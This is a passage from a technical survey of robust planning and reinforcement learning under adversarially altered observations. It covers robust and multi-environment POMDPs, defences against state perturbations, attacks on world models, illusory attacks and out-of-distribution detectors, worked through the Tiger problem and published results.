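| rFSCNet | 103.30 | 37.61 |
| Lower limit (a planner that sees the true state) | 94.24 | 31.19 |

On Aircraft, the loop closed more than half of the gap between the older method's result and the lower limit. On Evade, a pursuit game on a grid, the two methods were nearly equal. Extra nodes made the older method worse, probably because they gave it more variables to optimise and more poor solutions to get stuck in. On a third problem, Intercept, the older method with three nodes outperformed the loop.

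Galesloot and colleagues suggest that results on Intercept were poor because the task depends on gathering information, which their approximate planner does poorly. The planner uses Q_MDP, which assumes that it will see the true state after its next action. In Tiger, with a penalty of 20 and a growl accuracy of 0.6, Q_MDP would always assume that the next listen will reveal the tiger, so it would keep listening until one door led by eight growls. That takes 37 listens on average, while the best policy is to open a door after one.

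They also compared the loop with training on one fixed model or on random ones. The loop clearly did better on Aircraft and Intercept. On Evade, ignoring the uncertainty could work just as well, and on Avoid, training on the upper limits of the intervals was slightly better. The method covers uncertain sensors in theory, but all four problems have uncertain movements and reliable observation models, so these results don't measure how well it handles uncertain sensors.

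Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, point out that judging a policy requires finding nature's best reply to it, which is itself hard to compute. They also observe that in some robust POMDPs, the planner can find an optimal policy by considering only a few of nature's options. The Tiger problem with an observation accuracy between 0.6 and 0.85 is one example, because an ordinary planner that assumes 0.6 gets the best guarantee. Success on such a problem is weak evidence that a robust method works well, and Krale and colleagues propose benchmarks that a planner cannot solve by assuming that nature follows a simple strategy.

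### A few possible environments

Sometimes the designer can list the possible observation models. For example, the microphone might be uncorrupted, inverted or under the opposite kernel. In a multi-environment POMDP, nature picks one model from a finite list at the start and cannot change it afterwards.

In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) have the planner keep one belief per environment and rule out an environment when it receives an observation that is impossible there. Suppose growls usually come from the tiger's side in the honest environment, usually from the other side in the inverted one, and always from the other side in a third. After two growls on the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 in the honest environment, 0.03 in the inverted one and 0 in the third. If the second growl comes from the right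 instead, the first two beliefs return to 0.5 and the planner rules out the third environment.

The planner may have to randomize, which is never necessary in an ordinary POMDP. Brice and colleagues give an example with two environments. Each has its own best action, which earns a reward of 1 in that environment and 0 in the other. Tossing a coin between these two actions guarantees an average of 0.5, but tossing a coin between two other actions, neither of which is best in either environment, guarantees 0.75. Brice and colleagues also prove that with n environments, the planner never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies. It follows that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP.

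*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first algorithm for these problems. It treats the environment as part of the hidden state, so nature's choice of environment becomes a choice of starting belief. An ordinary solver first computes alpha-vectors. A linear program then finds the starting belief with the lowest value, the solver refines its answer at that belief, and these two steps repeat. A second linear program gives the probability with which the planner should choose each plan.

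For a single door and a microphone that is either honest or inverted, this can be calculated by hand. Trusting the growls returns 6.4 if the microphone is honest and −21.8 if it is inverted, and reversing them swaps these returns. An even mixture of the two strategies returns −7.7 in both cases, which is worse than the −5 from guessing at once. The worst starting belief for the planner is an even chance of inversion. The designer no longer has to choose a level of trust, but the worst case in effect sets it at 50%, where the limit on the planner's belief is most severe.

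Bovy, Probine and colleagues found that uncertainty about sensors was usually easier to handle than uncertainty about how the world changes. Their test problem is protecting an endangered bird about which experts disagree. In one instance, the program took 21 seconds when the experts disagreed about observations and 52 minutes when they disagreed about transitions. In the smallest instance, the observation case took longer (85 seconds against 59), and the models were partly random, so this is only a tendency.

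The newer algorithm of Brice and colleagues first computes the possible returns for short plans, discards those that are worse in every environment, and builds longer plans from the rest. On a small RockSample problem with a horizon of four steps, it took 0.23 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the older program. With a horizon of five steps, it also solved a problem with 574 states and 35 environments in 13 minutes, while the older program ran out of time after an hour. But the longest horizon the newer algorithm solved was seven steps, and the rovers in Zhang and Zhu's experiments took about twice that many, 14 per run.

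*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) again uses finite-state controllers, this time for long lists of environments. The method finds the environment where the current controller does worst, adjusts the controller to do better there, and repeats. It can handle more than a hundred thousand environments, but loses the guarantee of finding the best policy.

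### What caution costs

The main objection to robust planning is that it gives up too much return to guard against models that are unlikely or impossible. Tiger with a penalty of 20 and an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.85 is a fairly extreme case:

| Policy | Return if accuracy is 0.60 | Return if accuracy is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Open after one growl (the robust policy) | −3.0 | 4.5 |
| Wait for a lead of two | −3.1 | 6.4 |

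The robust planner gives up 1.9 in return when the microphone works normally, to gain less than 0.1 when it is faulty. If the planner can decline the task for a return of 0, it always does, and gives up the full 6.4.

One way to make the robust policy less conservative is to use a smaller set. If the lower limit is 0.61 instead of 0.60, the robust policy is to wait for a lead of two, which loses no reward when the microphone is honest. A designer who picked 0.60 because it was a round number would give up reward without noticing. Ruling out impossible changes also helps. Brice and colleagues argue that letting the model change at every step is needlessly conservative when the real environment is fixed. The honest-or-inverted microphone supports this, since the robust policy earns about 6 per door when the model is fixed and −5 when it can change at every step.

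Some evidence suggests that planning for the worst model in a small, well-chosen set sacrifices little reward. In the RockSample tests of Bovy, Probine and colleagues, the robust policy collected almost as much reward as policies made for each environment separately, and far more than a policy made for the wrong one. Computing it took between 2 and 65 times as long as solving the environments one by one. However, these environments differ in which rocks are good, so the tests show that a planner can do without a prior over rocks, but not how much reward it would lose by guarding against a corrupted sensor.

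A planner can also be less pessimistic by minimising regret, the difference between its return and the best return possible in the environment it turns out to be in. In Tiger with the option to walk away, declining has a regret of 6.4 if the microphone is uncorrupted, while playing with a lead of two has a regret of at most 3.1, so the planner plays. A method that Nakao and colleagues published in 2021 is less pessimistic in another way, because the planner learns nature's choice after each decision. In Tiger, someone would have to tell the planner how accurate each growl had been. It could then keep a single correct belief, but few planners with a corrupted sensor receive this information.

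The designer can also learn the set from data. A hundred test growls with the tiger's position known would put an uncorrupted microphone's accuracy between about 0.78 and 0.92. The robust policy for that range is again to wait for a lead of two, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the planner's expected reward. This method works well against ordinary wear if someone repeats the test often enough, but not against an attacker who arrives after the test, because the data describe the microphone before the attack. To cover that attacker, the designer has to include in the set everything the attacker could do to the microphone. If that includes replacing the growls with random ones, the lower limit is back at 0.5, and with a penalty of 100 the planner listens forever.

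## Learned agents that keep a belief about the true state

Robust planning requires a model of the world, or at least a set of possible models. An agent in deep reinforcement learning usually starts with neither and trains a neural network by trial and error to turn observations into actions. Researchers in this field often used to let the agent see the full state, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, so it had no use for a belief. A belief became useful when they began to attack the agent's observations. An agent that may receive a false state no longer knows the true one, so its problem becomes partially observable.

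### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised this problem as a state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a perturbation set B(s), which contains the states that an adversary may report when the true state is s. At each step the adversary picks a report ν(s) from B(s), and the agent acts on it. In planning terms, ν is a deceptive kernel that depends on the true state.

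Some researchers argue that a POMDP cannot describe an agent whose observations are altered by an adversary, because a POMDP's observation probabilities are fixed while the adversary adapts to the agent's policy. But once the adversary has settled on a rule for altering observations, even a random one, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, as Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham note in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024).

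An MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a state-adversarial MDP may not. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem is told where the tiger is, but an adversary can make the report name either side. Always opening the same door earns 10 if the tiger is behind the other door and loses 20 if it is not. Trusting the reports loses 20 wherever the tiger is, and choosing a door by coin toss averages −5. No policy earns 10 in both cases, and no deterministic policy matches the coin toss in both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a three-state example to prove that, when the agent acts on the latest report alone, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state and no deterministic policy that matches a random one from every starting state.

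*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* proves that even a policy that uses the whole history may not be optimal from every starting state. However, an optimal policy exists for any given probability distribution over starting states. Having to specify this distribution matters little for a POMDP planner, which needs a starting belief anyway.

### Smoothing the policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also showed that an attack reduces an agent's return by at most a constant α times the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at a state and at any state the adversary may report instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Since no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 times the largest reward, the bound is informative only when this distance is below about 0.01.

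The bound still suggested a defence, which is to penalise the agent during training when its action probabilities at a state differ from those at nearby states. This smoothing works well if nearby states require the same action, as when noise changes the pixels of an image but not what it shows. It does not help the agent work out which state is true. In the Tiger example, complete smoothing would make the agent act the same way after both reports, and so ignore them. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Korkmaz's finding that even leading robust agents remained vulnerable to some image changes that did not depend on the agents' policies.

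### Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning

In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), the agent keeps a set of states that could be true. The method assumes that each observation differs from the true state by at most ε. After each action, the agent replaces the set with every state it could have reached. After each observation, it removes the states more than ε away from that observation.

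Suppose a robot in a corridor of numbered squares knows that its reported position is off by at most two. If the report is 5, the robot is somewhere from 3 to 7. It then moves one square to the right, so the set of possible squares becomes 4 to 8. If the next report is 8, the robot must be somewhere from 6 to 10, which leaves only 6, 7 and 8. An attacker can prevent this narrowing by shifting every report by the same amount. The second report is then 6, and all five squares remain possible. If the attacker shifts a report by more than the assumed limit of two, the update can remove the true square or even leave the set empty, which is much like a belief update with a normaliser of zero.

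The set of possible states contains no probabilities, so it helps against errors of limited size but not against errors of limited frequency. In Tiger with growls, a tiger on either side can produce any growl, so the set still contains both sides after a hundred growls from the left.

The agent chooses actions using a learned function Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value across the set of states it considers possible, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. It also follows this rule during training, against simulated attacks. Because Q takes a single state as input, it cannot directly represent the benefit of an action that would narrow the set.

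Computing the exact set of possible states is impractical in large problems, so Sun and Zheng approximate it in two ways. For continuous states, a recurrent network with a built-in particle filter proposes possible states from the history of reports and actions. For video games, a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images, turns the received image into several clean ones that serve as the set. The diffusion model uses only the current image. It relies on the fact that adding noise to pixels almost always produces an image the game could never show.

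The table gives average scores without an attack and under PA-AD, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to find damaging observations. The attacker could change observations by up to ε = 0.5 in the continuous Gridworld, and each pixel by up to 15 of 255 brightness levels in the two Atari games.

| Agent | Gridworld, clean / attacked | Pong, clean / attacked | Freeway, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
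| Ordinary Q-learning network (DQN) | 156.5 / −35.9 | 21 / −21 | 34 / 0 |
| With smoothing (SA-DQN) | 20.8 / −67.8 | 21 / −20 | 30 / 0 |
| With smoothing and a worst-case estimate (WocaR) | −63 / −63.2 | 21 / −21 | 31.2 / 21.6 |
| Sun and Zheng | 163 / 177.2 | 19.9 / 19.3 | 28.8 / 28.8 |

The new agents' scores barely fell under attack, though their clean scores in the games were slightly lower. In Freeway, WocaR's agent always moved forward, which earns about 21 regardless of what the agent observes, so its score of 21.6 is not evidence of good perception. In Gridworld, both smoothed agents did far worse than the ordinary one even without an attack, so they are weak baselines there. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes.

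Sun and Zheng then tested the parts of their method separately. In Gridworld, under a different attack, the agent scored −71 with only the worst-case rule, 46 with only the belief, and 176 with both. In Pong, it lost every point with only the worst-case rule, scored 18.8 with only image cleaning, and scored 19.3 with both. They conclude that both parts matter, but image cleaning accounts for almost all of the Pong result.

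### Adversarial Counterfactual Error

Belaire and colleagues object that preparing for the worst possible state sacrifices too much when nobody attacks. They measure how much an agent overestimates its return when it takes its observation at face value:

ACoE = V(s_o) − U(b)

V(s_o) is the policy's value if the observed state s_o is true and nobody interferes. U(b) is the same policy's value under attack, given a belief b about the true state. Computing this gap is impractical for a learning agent, so they replace it with a sum of differences in reward:

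δ(s_o,b) = R(s_o,a) − R(b,a) + γ E[δ(s′_o,b′)]

Here a is the action the policy chooses and R(b,a) is its average reward under the belief b. The agent learns to maximise its ordinary return minus λδ, where λ sets the weight of the error δ.

In a one-step Tiger problem, suppose the report is "left" and the agent believes it with probability 0.7. Opening the right door earns 10 if the report is true and 1 on average under the belief, so δ is 9. Listening earns −1 either way, so its δ is 0. With λ = 1, opening scores 1 and listening scores −1, which are their expected rewards under the belief, and the agent opens the door. With λ = 2, opening scores −8 and listening still scores −1, so the agent listens. Setting λ above 1 therefore makes the agent more cautious than a planner that maximises expected reward.

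They prove that δ differs from the true gap by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the largest value of any state and Ξ limits how much the attack changes the distribution of the next observation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound can be as large as 9,900Ξ, although no state's value exceeds 100. The proof motivates the surrogate, but the bound is rarely small enough to guarantee that the surrogate is accurate.

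The belief itself is a rough substitute for a Bayesian one. The agent has no transition model, so it considers states within ε of its current observation and asks which of them an attacker would have disguised this way. The simpler version, A2B, gives more weight to a state if the policy would act very differently there. The other version, A3B, scores each candidate s by

z(s) = D(π(s_o)‖π(s)) / D(π(ν(s))‖π(s))

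where D is the KL divergence between action probabilities and ν(s) is the most disruptive report that a simulated attacker can find from s. The weight is proportional to e^z(s). A candidate gets a low score if the attacker had a much better lie available.

If the simulated attacker finds the most disruptive false observation, z is between 0 and 1, and no candidate can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. The observed state has z = 0, the lowest possible score. A3B therefore spreads its belief widely and treats an unaltered observation as the least likely explanation. A planner that did this on every step would learn very little from a working sensor.

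Training uses PPO, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate returns, and adds a third network to estimate δ. After each batch of runs, the algorithm subtracts λδ from its estimate of how good each action was, updates the policy, and refits the networks that estimate returns and δ.

The main tests used simulated walking and running bodies. Each result averages five trained policies over 50 episodes. The PGD attack follows the network's gradients to find a damaging change to the observation at each step, while the PA-AD attack accounts for effects further ahead.

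| Task | PPO, clean | PPO, PA-AD | A3B, clean | A3B, PGD | A3B, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | −388 | 5,538 | 5,110 | 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 427 | 5,341 | 5,292 | 4,931 |
| Hopper | 4,128 | 167 | 3,766 | 3,465 | 2,580 |
| Ant | 5,620 | −121 | 5,580 | 4,418 | 3,205 |

Under the PA-AD attack, A3B beat the best earlier method other than Protected by 3% to 10% in each task. Protected, which adapts over 800 complete runs against the attacker, did better than A3B in three of the four tasks. Belaire and colleagues point out that a self-driving car could not use Protected, because the car would have to crash before it could adapt.

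In a highway-driving simulator, PGD lowered A3B's score from 23.8 to 22.6 and PPO's from 24.8 to 15.2. On Pong, A3B kept the full 21 points. These scores are not comparable with Sun and Zheng's. In Sun and Zheng's PGD test on Pong, WocaR scored −21 with a limit of 15/255 (about 0.06), but it scored 20 in the PGD test by Belaire and colleagues, whose stated limit was higher, at 0.1. Either the two scales differ or the attack by Belaire and colleagues was much weaker.

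### False images that make sense

All these tests limit how much an attack may change each number or pixel. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the pessimistic method, argue that earlier defences looked strong because such attacks rarely change what an image means. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate false images that look real and follow plausibly from the images the agent has already seen.

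One version of the SHIFT attack removes the pedestrians from a crosswalk and changes nothing else. The other invents a consistent trajectory in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. The car drives on in both cases. SHIFT broke every known defence it was tested against, including Sun and Zheng's diffusion-based one, and reduced returns by more than half in various environments. A diffusion model trained to restore realistic images has nothing to repair when the altered image is already realistic. A3B would probably do poorly too, because an image with pedestrians is unlikely to lie within a small pixel distance of one without them. However, SHIFT is a worst case because it needs access to the true state and the agent's policy.

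### Whether memory corrects errors or carries them forward

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* measures the value of memory by computing near-optimal play for the agent and the adversary in a short version of Freeway. The game has two starting screens similar enough that the adversary can make one look like the other. The agent's value is 0.857 without an adversary. With an adversary, it is 0.759 if neither side has memory and 0.817 if both do, so memory recovers about three fifths of the loss.

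In a small game from the same paper, giving both sides memory lowers the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. The agent can always ignore its own memory, so the loss must come from the adversary's memory, which lets the adversary choose false observations based on the agent's first action.

Those agents play optimally. For trained agents, the best evidence comes from world models, networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Dreamer, a well-known family of world models, performs a learned version of the belief update. At each step, it predicts its next recurrent internal state from the last state and action, then corrects the prediction with the new image. *WMAttack* (2026), which automates the search for attacks on such agents, warns that false images may distort both the internal state and the futures the agent predicts from it.

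In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-style agents on 20 tasks. On four of the tasks, they also varied which frames they attacked to study the effect of timing. The table shows the share of the maximum score that two of the agents kept, averaged over five kinds of optimised attack and a range of attack strengths.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
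| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the run | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the run | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |

They say early attacks do more harm because the resulting errors stay in the agent's internal state. That is plausible, but an early attack can also make a walking robot fall over, which would lose it points even with a perfect memory. Clearing the memory halfway through a run would separate the two explanations.

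The sparse attacks are better evidence that clean images correct the internal state. R2-Dreamer kept a score of about 0.96 under sparse random noise. Optimised attacks on every second frame lowered that score by 0.22, but attacks on every fourth frame lowered it by only 0.03, so halving the number of attacked frames cut the damage to about an eighth. Tiger has a similar threshold, since an attacker must falsify 41% of the growls to cancel the planner's average progress.

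Pushing the agent's internal state as far as possible from its correct value was the most damaging attack in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task, compared with 32 for lowering the agent's estimate of its future return.

### When the encoder is the weak point

A world model can fail before it uses its memory. Its encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a predictor works from that code. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, altered images slightly so that the encoder gave them nearly the same code as a different scene. They prove that if two states with different futures can produce the same code, no predictor can be right about both, because identical codes give identical predictions.

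Their experiments support this. Training the predictor on attacked images brought little or no improvement and made the predictor worse on clean images. Training the encoder worked much better. They kept a frozen copy of the original encoder and trained the new encoder to give each attacked image the same code that the copy gives the clean version. In three tasks with the r2Dreamer model, the attack made the model rank the wrong plan higher in 90%, 63% and 77% of cases before this training, and in 15%, 13% and 7% after it.

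The proof applies to a predictor that receives only the current code. An agent with memory could still use earlier information to tell the two states apart. The proof also excludes attacks that change what the image shows, so it does not cover SHIFT.

Cleaning the images first is less reliable. In tests by Zhang, Tan and colleagues, image compression and filtering recovered some performance, but less when the attacker accounted for the cleaning. Cleaning may also blur the thin pole that the agent has to watch in a pole-balancing task.

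### Guarantees for learned policies

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers try to prove limits on the damage an attack can do. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) presents a method that searches for the largest image change that cannot lead to an unsafe state, such as a collision. The agent has one network that estimates the state and another that acts on the estimate. For a given limit ε on the image change, the method bounds how far an attacker can move the estimate, then finds which actions the attacker could cause. A tree search follows all these actions through a simulator. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, the method tries a larger ε.

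Like Robust Interval Search, this method yields a tolerance for one finished policy. In driving simulations with a horizon of 15 steps, the search visited fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible nodes, but policies without special training received no meaningful guarantee. The method also requires a deterministic world and a policy that uses only the latest image. Wu and colleagues call extending it to short histories straightforward, but the search would then also have to track what earlier false images could have made the agent remember.

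A second approach guarantees a minimum return. The agent adds its own random noise to every observation, so that an attacker's small changes make little difference to what it receives. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time without an attack, and the attacker's total change over the run is no larger than the standard deviation of the noise, it still succeeds at least 61% of the time. This argument holds however the policy uses its observations, so it should also cover an agent with memory. The limit on the total change is strict, though, because a Euclidean distance of 1 spread evenly over 100 frames allows a change of only 0.1 per frame.

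Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such guarantees to objectives that penalise variable returns. They found that training an agent to be more risk-averse generally raised its guaranteed return at first, especially against larger attacks, but too much risk aversion made the policies overly conservative and lowered it again.

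### What carries over to explicit planners

Barely noticeable changes to the input can mislead a neural network, but they cannot change what a Tiger planner observes, because it hears only "left" or "right". Across ten control tasks, R2-Dreamer kept 82% of the maximum score under random noise but only 35% to 42% under optimised noise with the same limits. Smoothing, image cleaning and encoder training mainly address this sensitivity. An explicit planner needs them only if a network supplies its observations, as in the camera-based planner of Schäfers and colleagues. If that network confuses two scenes, the planner can use only its previous belief and its other sensors to tell them apart.

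Sun and Zheng's set update should transfer well to explicit planners. A planner with a correct model can compute the update more accurately than a network can, and it could also track ordinary probabilities within the set. Frequent uncorrupted readings also help explicit planners, as the Tiger calculations showed.

Explicit planners should also be vulnerable to false observations that are consistent with one another. If such a planner received SHIFT's invented crossing, each image would fit its model and follow from the one before. The planner would become certain that the car had passed the pedestrians, while the normaliser in its belief update stayed in the usual range.

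## Detecting altered observations and checking them against other sensors

A planner can check every observation for signs of corruption using the normaliser in its belief update, Pr(o|b,a). The surprise of an observation is −ln Pr(o|b,a). A detector can sum the surprise over successive observations and compare the total with what an uncorrupted sensor would produce. This requires only the model the planner already has, not a model of the attack.

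### Surprise in the Tiger problem

At the start of a game, the first growl is equally likely to come from the left or the right. If it comes from the left, the second growl comes from the left with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and from the right with probability 0.255. However strong the planner's belief becomes, it still gives a contrary growl a probability of at least 0.15, so no single growl is unlikely enough to raise an alarm, and the detector has to track how often growls disagree.

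Two growls disagree 25.5% of the time if the microphone is uncorrupted and 50% of the time under the random kernel. A disagreeing pair therefore multiplies the odds of the random kernel by 0.5/0.255 = 1.96, and an agreeing pair multiplies them by 0.5/0.745 = 0.67. If the growls are random, the log-odds rise by 0.137 per pair on average, so it takes about 22 pairs to reach evidence of 20 to 1, a rise of ln 20 = 3.0.

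No single game lasts that long. A planner that opens a door at a lead of two hears two pairs per game under the random kernel, so it has to pool the growls from about 11 games. By then it has scored about 170 points less than it would have with an unaltered microphone.

| What happens to the growl | Pairs that disagree | Pairs for 20 to 1 | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.5% | – | – |
| Weakening kernel | 48% | 26 | 13 |
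| Random kernel | 50% | 22 | 11 |
| Every reading inverted | 25.5% | never | never |
| Opposite kernel | 0% | 11 | 11 |

The opposite kernel is detectable because its growls agree too often. Detecting it takes half as many growls as detecting the random kernel, but every game ends after one pair, so the planner still loses 11 games. A detector that looks only for high surprise would miss it. A perfect new microphone would also produce growls that always agree, so a detector can tell from the record that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Telling the weakening kernel from the random one is even harder and would take about 3,700 pairs.

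Inverting the observations leaves the disagreement rate at 25.5%. The planner cannot detect the inversion however many times it listens, for the same reason that listening could not raise its trust above the starting value.

The most damaging use of a single alteration per game is to reverse the first correct growl, but this attack is easier to catch. The first two growls then disagree 72% of the time, and a detector that compares only those two growls needs about six games. All these figures assume that the tampering continues from game to game. An attacker who tampers only once gives the detector too little data.

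In RockSample, a single reading can be enough to suggest that observations have been altered, such as a check at a rock that contradicts a nearly certain belief about it. But the contradiction doesn't show which readings are false, and they may be the earlier checks made from a distance.

### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied how much damage an attacker can do while avoiding this kind of detection. Let ρ be the probability distribution over everything the victim observes and does in a run without an attack, and let ρ_ν be the corresponding distribution under attack ν. They measure the attack's detectability by the KL divergence D(ρ‖ρ_ν). An ε-illusory attack lowers the victim's return as much as possible while keeping this divergence at or below ε.

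If ε is 0, the attack is a perfect illusory attack. The victim's observations then have exactly the same distribution as without an attack, although the true states behind them differ. Any detector that raises a false alarm in 3% of clean runs will therefore also raise an alarm in 3% of attacked runs.

An attacker that avoids detection may do less damage, as a one-step example shows. The world starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the victim earns 1 on average if it sees the true state. An attacker that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees A in two thirds of the runs instead of one third, which gives 20-to-1 evidence of tampering after about 13 runs. To stay hidden, the attacker can report B whenever the state is A, and report A in only half of the runs that start in B. The victim then sees the usual proportions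 and earns 1/6 on average.

In the Tiger problem, an attacker can stay hidden and still do almost as much damage. Inversion is a perfect illusory attack, and it lowers the unaware planner's return almost as much as the opposite kernel does. The two sides of the problem are interchangeable, unlike A and B, which are not equally common.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks from the same kind of symmetry. The attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image. It then ignores the real world and simulates each new observation, drawing it from the normal transition probabilities given the previous false observation and the victim's latest action. The victim responds to the simulation while its actions move a real machine that it can't see. The attacker needs an accurate model of the world and the freedom to change observations by any amount.

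They also trained ε-illusory attacks and compared them with a standard learned attack under the same limit on the size of each change. The victim's detector used a set of neural networks to predict each next state and scored the prediction error. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule added up how far the scores exceeded their usual average and raised an alarm when the sum passed a threshold. The table gives the victim's average return, with the share of runs that set off the detector in brackets.

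| Task | No attack | Standard attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The ε-illusory attacks did at least two thirds as much damage as the standard attack in every task, and the detector almost never flagged them. On Hopper, however, the perfect attack did only about a sixth as much damage as the standard attack.

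The 0% on HalfCheetah is suspiciously low. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, and that many clean runs would have set off about 30 alarms. The training penalised the squared difference between each false observation and the predicted one, so the attacker probably learned to send observations that were more predictable than real ones. A detector that also raised an alarm when surprise was too low might have caught it, as it would catch the opposite kernel in Tiger.

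Ten graduate students also watched short videos of the two simpler tasks and marked those that looked different from an introductory clip. They marked 34% of the clean videos, 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack, and more than 80% of those with either of two standard attacks. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and a group of ten is too small to rule out a modest difference in how often people mark clean videos and those with illusory attacks. The gap between the illusory and standard attacks is much too large to be due to chance.

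*Illusory Attacks* limits the total divergence over a whole run. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021), which covers attacks on a planner's actions, limits the average divergence per step. The lower this average is, the longer it takes before the victim can detect the attack. In Tiger, a divergence of 0.137 per pair meant a wait of 22 pairs.

### What later detectors achieved

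Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the detector in those experiments checks each step separately, whereas a smudge on a lens causes related errors over successive steps. They kept the amount of sensor noise constant and changed only whether successive errors were correlated. Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics from the last ten observations and measures how easily a set of random decision trees can separate them from normal data.

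The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On these sensor tests, the older detector averaged 0.59, while DEXTER scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on CartPole. When the noise was light and correlated from one step to the next, DEXTER raised an alarm after 23 steps on average, compared with 139 for the older detector. The older detector was better at detecting severe, sudden changes in how the environment behaves.

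*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only two statistics instead of the 794: the average of the recent window and the similarity of its last value to the earlier ones. The average AUROC on the sensor tests rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and training took about two seconds instead of 20 minutes.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a lunar-landing game. The best detectors found added noise and missing readings almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. When the readings were correct but delayed, the best AUROC was 0.70. Catching 95% of the delayed steps would have meant false alarms on 85% of the clean ones.

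Mittag and colleagues also found that one detector's success depended on the timing of the faults. Its scores drifted during every run and the faults always came late, so it seemed to separate faulty steps from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.90. When they compared faulty steps with clean steps from the same point in a run, the AUROC fell to 0.54. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since applied this stricter comparison in six environments.

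Nasvytis and colleagues cite illusory attacks as a reason for their work, but neither they nor the two later studies tested one. Better detectors should catch more imperfect illusory attacks, but they cannot catch perfect ones, because the observations contain no evidence of the attack.

### Evidence that the attacker does not control

Adding a second microphone in Tiger lets the planner detect that one has been inverted. Two unaltered microphones that are each 85% accurate disagree 25.5% of the time. If one is inverted, they disagree 74.5% of the time, and about six listens give 20 to 1 evidence of the inversion. The planner still can't tell which one is inverted, because the disagreement rate is the same either way. For that, it needs a third microphone or some reason to think one of the two is harder to tamper with. This check can't detect an attacker who inverts both microphones, because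 they then agree as often as unaltered ones.

The controllers' radar was such a second sensor in the Dan Air incident, but somebody also has to act on the disagreement.

Observed rewards are even more informative, since the result of opening one door is strong evidence of whether the microphone is inverted. Seeing rewards also cuts the time needed to detect the random kernel from 11 games to two or three. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim sees no rewards during an attack, partly because rewards in many tasks arrive too late to prevent the damage. In Tiger, too, the planner has already opened the tiger's door by the time the reward reveals that the microphone is inverted.

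A planner that knows how the world moves can detect a careless attack, such as one that makes a drone's position jump. A perfect illusory attack is designed to obey the laws of motion, so the planner needs some information that the attacker can't alter. A known starting position would be enough to reveal that the first observation was mirrored. An independent motion sensor would also help, because it measures the real movement rather than the simulated movement.

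### Choosing which sensors to query

A planner can choose its sensors with the attacker in mind. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender that picks a movement and a set of sensors to query at each step. The attacker sees the true state and the query, then blocks some of the sensors. The defender wants a strategy that reaches its goal with probability 1 whatever the attacker blocks.

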